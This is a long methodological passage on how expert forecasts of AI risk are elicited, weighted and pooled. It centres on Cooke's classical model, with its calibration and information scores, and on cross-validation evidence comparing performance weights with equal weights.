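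Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a group's answer doubles when the question is reversed, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Answers are more stable when the wording stays the same, and the median for extinction was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Both surveys used both versions of the question, so this 13-year shift is probably a real change of opinion, but it is smaller than the 17-year gap between answers to the two versions.

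Weighting by expertise would help with this problem only if the wording affected knowledgeable people less. Analysts could check that before any forecast comes due by comparing how much answers differ between versions of the question among people who have thought a lot about the subject and among people who haven't. A smaller difference in the first group would show that its opinions are more settled, though they could still be wrong.

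### Expert and non-expert predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace explained that the column they had used to separate the two groups recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether the person was an expert. "Expert authority" was one of several methods listed, so an expert who used a model would have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

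Even without the error, the study would have shown only that the two groups gave similar dates, not that they were equally accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future. The later surveys also show which characteristics, such as region of study, go with earlier or later predictions, but not which go with more accurate ones. Researchers can now start to learn which characteristics do from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members also make forecasts that can be checked within a few years.

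### Choosing who answers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts identified their own areas of expertise, which affected the results by determining who rated each risk. Between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each risk, and the researchers averaged their ratings. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

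This amounts to a self-rating with only two values. It ignores the difference between people who would rate themselves 3 and people who would rate themselves 5, which may reflect modesty more than knowledge. But modest experts may exclude themselves entirely. People also tend to specialise in problems they consider serious, so the method may make every risk look more serious than the whole panel would judge it to be. If specialists in some risks are more alarmed than specialists in others, the method will also distort the ranking of risks.

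The answers can be at least partly checked. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030, so they should expect an average of at least 1.8 of those 18 to do so (18 × 0.1), whether or not the risks are independent. If none does, the panel was probably too pessimistic, but the evidence would be weak because a single event could count under several risks, so the forecasts may all fail together.

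The researchers also ranked industries by how vulnerable they are to AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, describes the scores as weighted means but does not explain the weights.

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the parts of a risk instead of the whole. For a cyberattack, for example, the parts are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. Experts estimate how AI would change these numbers. They might assume that a certain coding task is the hardest an AI model can do, and estimate the chance that a criminal group using the model could develop a certain kind of malware.

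Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming and colleagues used in their Great Barrier Reef study. As in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues studied, experts give a range, a best guess and a level of confidence, and revise them after a discussion. They also do simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning. The exercises serve only as training, and experts who do badly on them get the same weight as those who do well.

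A computer then combines the answers by simulating the attack many times. In each simulation, it picks one expert at random with equal probability and draws all the numbers from that expert's answers. The average result is an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' overall estimates.

The order in which an analyst combines experts' answers can matter as much as the experts' weights. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance of success while another, equally weighted, gives each 10%. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives overall estimates of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the two experts' answers for each step first gives each step a 50% chance, and the attack 25%.

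Murray and colleagues tested the knowledge of one cybersecurity expert who reviewed their work. They altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he knew the subject well enough to spot a figure that didn't fit. But the test compared his judgments with the modellers' own estimates, and no outcomes were available to show whether those estimates were right.

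Suitable experts are scarce, and a single risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model produce estimates in the role of five cybersecurity specialists with invented backgrounds, and averaged the estimates with equal weights. The trends in these estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. The two groups differed from each other, so the match is not much evidence of accuracy.

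*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to discuss who should supply such estimates. Participants thought that good estimates require people who know both the risk and AI, and that very few people do. Some well-calibrated generalist forecasters might compete with specialists on certain questions, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether these generalists could judge how much an AI model would help with one step of a cyberattack. They also note that weather forecasters combine competing models, weighting each by its predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, whereas the catastrophes in AI risk models have never happened.

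### Rating the evidence

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests asking experts about the evidence for and against a catastrophe as well as its probability. Policymakers would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, and would treat whatever remains as ignorance.

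Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls *Belief*, is 1/6. The evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. *Plausibility* is Belief plus ignorance, or 4/6. A probability uses only the sides you have seen, so it is 1/3.

Experts with very different states of knowledge can therefore give the same probability. An expert who gives AI extinction a 25% chance might have strong evidence on both sides (0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance) or almost none (0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance). An equally weighted pool treats both answers the same.

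The distinction matters when the analyst combines experts' judgments. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, and shows how the combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. When experts conflict, Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
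|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the combined figure of 4.2% is far below both experts' answers. Each expert's evidence is mostly against a catastrophe, and the rule adds their evidence together as if they had gathered it independently. AI experts often rely on the same papers, so this would count the same evidence twice. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a version of the geometric pool, which gives a result between the two answers.

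Asking experts about evidence could help explain why they disagree. Two experts may agree on the case for a catastrophe and differ only on the case against it, so they can focus their discussion on the case against it. But an expert's account of the evidence is still a personal judgment. Lohn suggests measuring ignorance by, for example, asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, which is very close to a self-rating. As with self-ratings, the panel's average reply is probably more useful than the differences between its members' replies.

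Lohn also allows the analyst to discount an expert who seems less reliable. If the analyst considers an expert 30% reliable, 30% of that expert's evidence counts and the other 70% becomes ignorance. Discounting a lone expert leaves the probability unchanged, but when two experts disagree, it works much like a weight. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and another at 40%, neither reports any ignorance, and the analyst combines them by Dempster's rule. If the analyst considers the first 90% reliable and the second 30%, the combined probability is 6%. Swapping the reliabilities raises it to 32%, so the analyst still needs a good reason for judging one expert more reliable than the other.

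## How Cooke's classical model turns seed answers into weights

Roger Cooke's classical model replaces the analyst's opinion of each expert's reliability with the expert's results on seed questions. Cooke developed it at Delft University of Technology and described it fully in a 1991 book. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used the model on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear accidents and office rents. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the true values fit it.

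### The calibration score

For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The middle number is the expert's median, and the three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts the share of true values that fell into each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and calculates the relative information, which measures how far s is from p:

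I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's percentages are right and the N seeds are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the upper tail of that distribution:

Calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected proportions by at least as much as this expert did, by chance alone. The table shows the scores for some possible results on 20 seeds.

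| True values in each bin | Inside the 90% range | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 9 / 9 / 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 / 8 / 8 / 2 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 / 7 / 7 / 3 | 70% | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4 / 6 / 6 / 4 | 60% | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 50% | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

In the third row, for example, s is (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15). The two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.15 × ln 3 = 0.330 and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.45) = −0.176, so I is 0.154. Multiplying by 40 gives 6.1, and a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 6.1 about 10% of the time.

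An expert can also score poorly without missing many true values. With counts of 1/14/4/1, 18 of the 20 true values fall inside the 90% ranges, but the score is only 0.12 because most of the values lie below the medians. Similarly, in the office-rent study that Cooke and Goossens describe, the equally weighted pool had a poor calibration score because only 4 of the 16 rents were above its medians, even though those medians were slightly closer to the actual rents than the performance-weighted pool's.

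The model ignores how close an expert's medians are to the true values because seeds come in different units, which makes distances hard to average. Hanea and Nane construct a case in which this has an odd result. Two experts give identical answers to ten seeds, except that one gets four medians exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median in the bin below it, so the exact answers change that expert's counts from 1/4/4/1 to 1/6/2/1 and lower the score from 0.83 to 0.39.

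### The information score

An expert could achieve good calibration with very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The analyst chooses the same background range for every expert. For a percentage, it can be 0 to 100. For other quantities, it usually runs from the lowest 5% point any expert gave to the highest 95% point, plus a tenth of that distance at each end. For seeds, the analyst widens the background range if necessary to include the true value.

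The information score compares the expert's probabilities with those of someone who considers every value in the background range equally likely. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the background range that the four bins take up, the score for one question is:

Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The expert's overall score is the average over the seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the rule of thumb that doubling the score corresponds to halving the range. This roughly holds for these two experts, but each further halving adds only about 0.6, so the rule fails for experts who already score 2 or 3.

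The information score depends on how an expert spreads probability within the range, as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane show that answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although their range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because they put a 45% probability between 15 and 17. Since the background range usually depends on everyone's answers, one expert's extreme answer can also raise all the others' information scores.

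### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff, α:

Weight ∝ calibration score × information score, if calibration score ≥ α; otherwise 0

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, answer the same 20 seed questions. B gives narrower ranges than A, and C gives the narrowest. The table leaves out the cutoff for now.

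| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 9 / 9 / 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 82.7% |
| B | 3 / 7 / 7 / 3 | 0.105 | 1.2 | 0.126 | 17.3% |
| C | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.00014 | 1.8 | 0.00025 | 0.03% |

C has three times A's information score but almost no weight. C would need an information score of more than 4,000 to match A's weight. Among the 322 experts from older studies whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted, information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so they determine most of the weight, and information scores mainly separate experts with similar calibration.

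The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff. The lowest score keeps every expert, the next lowest drops the worst-calibrated one, and the highest keeps only the best-calibrated. For each cutoff, the analyst pools the remaining experts' answers to the seed questions and scores the pool as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

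In the example, A alone scores 0.6. A pool of A and B cannot have an information score above the weighted average of their individual information scores, which is 0.70, so it can beat A alone only if its calibration score is above 0.85. With 20 seeds, this takes a nearly perfect result. Counts of 1/8/10/1 would be enough, with a calibration score of 0.97, but 1/7/11/1 would not, with 0.83. B will therefore probably end up with no weight.

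When no single expert is that well calibrated, a pool can more easily outscore its members. Even so, one expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. The procedure can also miss the best combination. Hanea and Nane describe a study in which three experts tied for the best calibration score. The optimised pool included all three and did worse than any of them alone. Leaving out a particular one of the three would have restored the score.

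People who commission these studies sometimes object to giving an expert zero weight. Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that the other experts have already contributed that expert's knowledge. This is true only if the others gave similar answers. A zero-weight expert still influences the result by helping to set the background range. In one study of melting ice sheets, removing such an expert from the panel altogether lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

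### Pooling an AI quantity

Suppose the target question for A, B and C is what percentage of large companies will suffer a serious cyberattack by AI agents in 2028. The analyst turns each expert's three points into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin, and then takes the weighted average of the distributions.

| | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
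| Expert A | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Expert B | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Expert C | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 41.7 | 79.3 |
| Performance weights, no cutoff | 5.3 | 25.3 | 49.6 |
| Performance weights, only A above the cutoff | 5 | 20 | 45 |

C's view that most companies will be attacked clearly shifts the equally weighted pool but barely changes the others. Neither A nor B gave a similar view, so the standard reply about zero weights would be wrong here. Whether the panel should ignore C depends on whether C's overconfidence on the seed questions means C is also wrong about cyberattacks.

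Averaging the experts' points directly would be simpler but misleading. With equal weights, it gives 35, 45 and 58, a much narrower range than the pool's, which wrongly suggests that the experts nearly agreed. Cooke and colleagues give a more extreme example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. They also describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

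The analyst can also recalculate the weights for each question, using each expert's information score on that question. These item weights give experts more weight on questions where their ranges are narrow. They make little difference here, giving A 84% and B 16%, because the calibration scores stay the same.

### Why honest ranges pay in the long run

An expert who knows how the scoring works might be tempted to state overly narrow ranges to gain information points. The table shows the calibration scores of two experts whose 90% ranges contain 80% and 70% of the true values, with the misses split evenly above and below the ranges.

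| Seeds | Score with 80% inside | Score with 70% inside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.006 | 49 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 32,000 to 1 |

Both scores fall toward zero as the seeds accumulate, and the gain in information is too small to make up for it. But Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, however many seeds there are. Cooke proves in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) that, with enough seeds, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule asymptotically strictly proper.

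The guarantee requires a cutoff above zero but does not specify its value, so the analyst can optimise it. Cooke also considers searching directly for the weights that give the pool the best score on the seed questions. He reports that on real data such weights generally do not reflect how well the individual experts did, and that experts might try to exploit them.

The guarantee does not apply with few seeds. On ten seeds, an expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten true values scores at most 0.55. With nine inside, the best possible score is 0.68. The highest possible score, 0.83, goes to an expert with eight inside and one miss on each side, whose 90% ranges were right 80% of the time. This happens because perfect calibration would put half a true value in each outer bin, which is impossible, and the formula scores one as closer to a half than none. Hanea and Nane add that the chi-squared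 distribution is a poor approximation with ten seeds, so the scores are not accurate p-values.

### Treating a p-value as a measure of skill

In the table above, neither expert's skill changes from row to row, but the ratio of their scores rises from 6:1 to 32,000:1. The calibration score is a p-value, which measures how strongly the data contradict the hypothesis that the expert is perfectly calibrated, so it depends on the amount of data as well as on how miscalibrated the expert is. The more seeds a panel answers, the more of the weight goes to the best-calibrated expert, even if the others are nearly as good.

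Analysts can limit this by using a smaller N in the formula while keeping the observed shares, as if there had been fewer seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend the adjustment only for comparing studies with different numbers of seeds. They consider equal weights a much better choice than weights tuned in this way if every expert in a panel is very badly calibrated.

Luck also has a large effect on the scores of good experts. If two perfectly calibrated experts have independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, there is a 50% chance that one score is at least double the other and a 10% chance that it is at least ten times as high. Their weights would differ by the same factor even though the experts are equally good. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, but the weight formula multiplies by the score, so those differences carry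 over into the weights.

A short test often ranks experts wrongly, too. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time and another's only 80%. On ten seed questions, the better expert's ranges contain more of the true values 62% of the time, the two experts tie 21% of the time, and the worse expert scores higher 17% of the time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports a similar objection by Bolger and Rowe, who say that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

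A high score also does not prove that an expert is well calibrated, because a small sample of questions may not reveal poor calibration. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, therefore used a test that instead assumes the expert is badly calibrated until the answers show that the true coverage of the ranges is within 5 percentage points of the target. They found that the test has little power with the 10 to 30 questions a study can realistically include. In a Japanese study of geological disposal, the expert with the best hit rate captured 14 of 16 true values in 90% ranges, which was not enough to pass.

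Cooke replies to such criticism that the model rejects nobody and uses the p-value only to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities. That answers the complaint about proof, but the weights can still be unstable. In the office-rent study, Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 seeds one at a time, and 8 of the removals changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another. With all 16 seeds, portfolio manager 1 had all the weight. Managers 1 and 3 together would have scored higher, but manager 2 was better calibrated than manager 3, so any cutoff that admitted 3 also admitted 2. Dropping certain seeds put 3 ahead of 2, so a cutoff could then admit 3 without 2.

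Cooke and colleagues found even larger swings in a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They recalculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1. Weights this unstable could still be useful, since several good experts might be nearly interchangeable, but only testing the weights on new questions can show whether they are useful.

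### Ranges for quantities and probabilities of events

The classical model scores ranges for quantities, but many judgments about AI risk are probabilities of a single event, such as a 2% or 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. An analyst can sometimes turn such an event into a quantity, for instance by treating a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity as the upper end of a range for the number of deaths.

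However, the seeds test only three points of each distribution, and an extreme outcome may lie beyond the last of them. In the cyberattack example, A gave a 5% chance that more than 45% of companies will be attacked. The analyst's rule spreads that 5% evenly between 45% and 100%, which implies a 1.8% chance that more than 80% will be attacked. A never gave that 1.8% estimate, and no seed result can show whether it is right.

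The alternative is to ask for probabilities of events in the seed questions as well. Cooke's 1991 book includes a version of the model for such questions, but analysts have rarely used that version. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two kinds of question in one study, and doubt that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

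In the event version, experts sort events into probability bins. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, use ten, so that an event in the 0–10% bin counts as a forecast of 5%, one in the 10–20% bin as 15%, and so on. If nᵢ events are in bin i, with a nominal probability of pᵢ, and a share sᵢ of them happen, the discrepancy for that bin is:

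2nᵢ × [sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))]

The analyst adds up the ten discrepancies, and the calibration score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with 10 degrees of freedom exceeds the total. As a rule of thumb, the chi-squared approximation needs at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences in each bin. The 5% bin then needs 80 events, and all ten bins together need 288. In the geopolitical forecasting data that the 2019 paper analyses, none of the 150 participants answered more than 96 questions over four years.

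The paper proposes another score for smaller samples, which compares the total number of events that happen with the total expected from the bins. Opposite errors cancel out in this score. Someone who gives 5% to ten events that all happen and 95% to ten that all fail to happen would get a perfect score, because the expected total is ten and ten events happened. With ten-point bins, either method treats forecasts of 2% and 9% as identical, although that is the kind of difference that divides people on AI risk.

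The Brier score avoids bins and rewards honesty on each question, not only in the long run. The 2019 paper objects that the average Brier score has no known distribution, so analysts cannot convert it into a p-value as the classical model does. They could still base weights on it directly, but for rare events the scores are too close together. If one forecaster always says 2%, another always says 10%, and 10% of the events happen, their average scores approach 0.0964 and 0.0900. Weights inversely proportional to these scores would approach 48% and 52%, and asking more questions would not move them further apart.

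### How many questions separate 2% from 10%

An analyst might instead give all the weight to whichever of these two forecasters has the better Brier score. The 2% forecaster's penalty is 0.1504 larger than the other's for each event that happens, and the 10% forecaster's is 0.0096 larger for each one that doesn't. The 2% forecaster therefore scores better if fewer than 6% of the events happen. The table shows how often the wrong forecaster scores better if the events are independent and one of the two is exactly right.

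| Questions with known outcomes | 10% forecaster wins, though 2% is right | 2% forecaster wins, though 10% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 20 | 6% | 39% |
| 40 | 5% | 22% |
| 90 | 1% | 10% |
| 145 | 0.3% | 4% |

With 20 questions, about as many as a demanding seed test would include, the forecaster who greatly underestimates the danger wins 39% of the time. With 10 to 145 questions, the mistakes favour the less worried forecaster, because a set of questions can easily contain fewer rare events than expected.

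Counting the events directly is more efficient. If the analyst sides with the 10% forecaster when five or more events happen, and with the 2% forecaster otherwise, about 90 questions are enough to keep the chance of each kind of mistake below 5%. The two forecasters must actually say 2% and 10% on these questions, because the analyst can't use questions on which they agree to tell them apart. The analyst would need more questions if the outcomes were dependent or the events were rarer. For example, telling 0.2% from 1% takes about 900 questions.

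So many questions are needed because an event that doesn't happen is weak evidence about which forecaster is right. An event is five times as likely to happen if the 10% forecaster is right (0.10/0.02), but only 1.09 times as likely not to happen if the 2% forecaster is right (0.98/0.90). It therefore takes about 19 non-events to outweigh a single event. If the century ends without an AI catastrophe, that alone will be slight evidence that the people who said 2% judged the risk better than those who said 10%.

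## Whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions

Unstable weights can still improve a forecast. The first large body of evidence on whether they do came from the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, whose 521 experts gave about 67,000 probability distributions. For each panel, Cooke and Goossens compared the performance-weighted pool with the equally weighted pool and the best single expert, and ranked the three by combined score, which is the calibration score times the information score.

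| Highest combined score on the seed questions | Panels |
|---|---|
| Performance-weighted pool, ahead of both rivals | 27 |
| Performance-weighted pool consisting of the best expert alone | 15 |
| Best expert, ahead of both pools | 2 |
| Equally weighted pool | 1 |

Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels. Equal weights did better against the best expert. The equally weighted pool was better calibrated than that expert in 25 panels but more informative in only 2.

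One objection is that the comparison unfairly favored the performance weights, because the analysts judged them on the same seed questions used to set them and by the same formula. Among ten perfectly calibrated experts, whose calibration scores differ only by luck, the highest score averages 0.91, but the expert who earned it averages 0.5 on new questions.

Cooke and Goossens acknowledged that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seed questions, this would "cast a long shadow over performance-based combination". The best check would be to wait for the answers to the target questions. The investment firm in the office-rent study did retrieve the actual rents a year later, but most panels exist because nobody can observe the answer in time. Researchers have therefore mostly computed weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest.

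### Clemen's critique and the first tests

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the model performs on questions that were not used to set its weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the answer to the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time.

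*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) reports that half of Clemen's numbers were checked and found correct, but argues that the procedure is biased against performance weights. Removing a seed question shifts weight from the experts who answered it well to those who answered it badly, so the reweighted combination tends to predict that question badly.

He later illustrated this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. An analyst who weights each expert by the probability their forecast gave to these results would weight them equally and predict 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the weighted forecast gives heads 68% and the omitted tail only 32%. Whichever toss is left out, its actual result gets 32%.

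The example depends on the tosses coming out exactly even. If seeds are independent, a left-out seed doesn't affect the weights used to predict it, so the procedure is fair on average for scores calculated one question at a time. Cooke's objection is stronger against the way researchers used the procedure here. Each prediction came from a different set of weights, but they calculated one calibration score for all the predictions, as if a single pool had made them.

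In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance and equal weights. A year earlier, they had found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies. Cooke reports that many scores in the earlier paper don't match the original studies. For a panel on space debris, for example, Lin and Cheng gave the performance-weighted pool a combined score of 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. Because of these discrepancies, neither of their results is strong evidence.

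Cooke's own test used 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each. He computed weights from half the seeds, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times if the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because both comparisons in a study involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one in two. If each study counts once and ties are left out, the probability of such a result by chance is about 3%.

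This small test is also some of the best evidence that good calibration persists. The performance-weighted pool was better calibrated than the equally weighted one in 13 comparisons, worse in 7 and tied in 6. Each half had enough seed questions to make the scores meaningful.

### Colson and Cooke's cross-validation

The largest tests use many different splits of the seeds. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, corrected some errors in Eggstaff's program and ran it on 33 newer studies. They preferred to set the weights with 80% of the seeds, because smaller sets gave very unstable weights. For example, a study with ten seeds has 45 possible sets of eight. For each set, they computed the weights from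 those eight seeds and scored the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the other two. They then averaged each pool's scores over all 45 splits and divided the performance-weighted average by the equally weighted one.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The ratio had a geometric mean of 1.44, an average that treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite. On the seeds used to set the weights, the ratio averaged 3.36, which means much of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions. The ratio also varied widely between studies, from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors.

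Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them, with an average ratio of 1.63. The ratio was about 2.0 in studies where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 in the others.

However, 20% of the seeds is usually only two or three questions, too few to expose overconfidence. For example, an expert might give ranges from 30 to 70 that contain the true value 90% of the time. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, halving the ranges to 40–60 lowers that to about 59%. On 20 seeds, this would typically reduce the calibration score to about 0.006. On two seeds, the average calibration score falls only from 0.56 to 0.32, while the information score rises from 0.55 to 1.15, so overconfidence raises the expert's combined score by about a fifth.

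Small test sets measure calibration poorly, and this affects the two pools unequally if one is narrower and less well calibrated than the other. Colson and Cooke recognise the measurement problem but argue that it affects both pools equally. Their study of health-insurance grants in Nebraska shows how much the difference can matter.

| Share of seeds used to set the weights | Studies won by performance weights, of 33 | Average ratio | Ratio in the Nebraska study |
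|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 | 1.89 |

On all ten Nebraska seeds, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for equal weights, and its combined score was about a fifth as high. Yet it easily outperformed equal weights when the test had only one or two questions, most likely because its ranges were twice as informative and the tests were too short for its poor calibration to lower its score much.

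The even split is a useful check because it leaves more questions for the test. Performance weights still beat equal weights overall, but they won only 22 studies, and the average ratio was 1.28. However, this split leaves only about five seeds for setting the weights in a typical study. The real advantage could be larger or smaller than either split suggests. The combined score is also only one way to balance calibration against narrowness.

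### Calibration and the central estimate

Performance weights did not improve calibration in the newer studies. Over the 49 studies, their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. If the misses were evenly split above and below the ranges, these averages would mean that the 90% ranges contained only about 75% of the true values with performance weights and nearly 90% with equal weights. Performance weights had a higher combined score because their ranges were narrower. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, their information score was about double that of equal weights.

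Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. Someone choosing how high to build a dike may prefer a wide range that contains the true value nine times in ten. A narrower range could be more useful to someone comparing several policies, even if it misses the true value somewhat more often.

A pool's central estimate can improve even if its calibration does not. The evidence on central estimates is mixed:

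- In 2008, Cooke reported that an earlier analysis at Delft had found no significant difference between the two pools in how close their medians were to the true values.
- Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions on new questions. These came from only 62 studies, and each extra seed roughly doubles the number of splits, so a few studies with many seeds supplied most of the predictions.
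- Cooke and colleagues compared both pools with a simple average of the experts' medians. The simple average's error was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool.

A ratio of 1.65 is a 39% reduction in error (1 − 1/1.65), not 65% as Cooke and colleagues describe it. The equally weighted pool reduces error by 32%, so most of the improvement comes from asking experts for full ranges and pooling those instead of averaging their best guesses. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by about 12%. That figure is probably too high for new questions, because the comparison used the same seeds that had set the weights.

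When a panel estimates the chance of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, its experts give single probabilities, not ranges. The larger part of this improvement comes from pooling ranges, so such a panel could get only the smaller gain from performance weights.

### The random expert test

Performance weights can help only if some experts really are better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested the opposite assumption, which they call the random expert hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, differences in scores come from chance influences such as fatigue, distraction or the choice of seed questions.

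If that is true, it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned the panel's answers to each seed question to imaginary experts. They scored the imaginary experts and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If a real panel has a few well-calibrated members, shuffling mixes their answers with everyone else's, and their high scores disappear.

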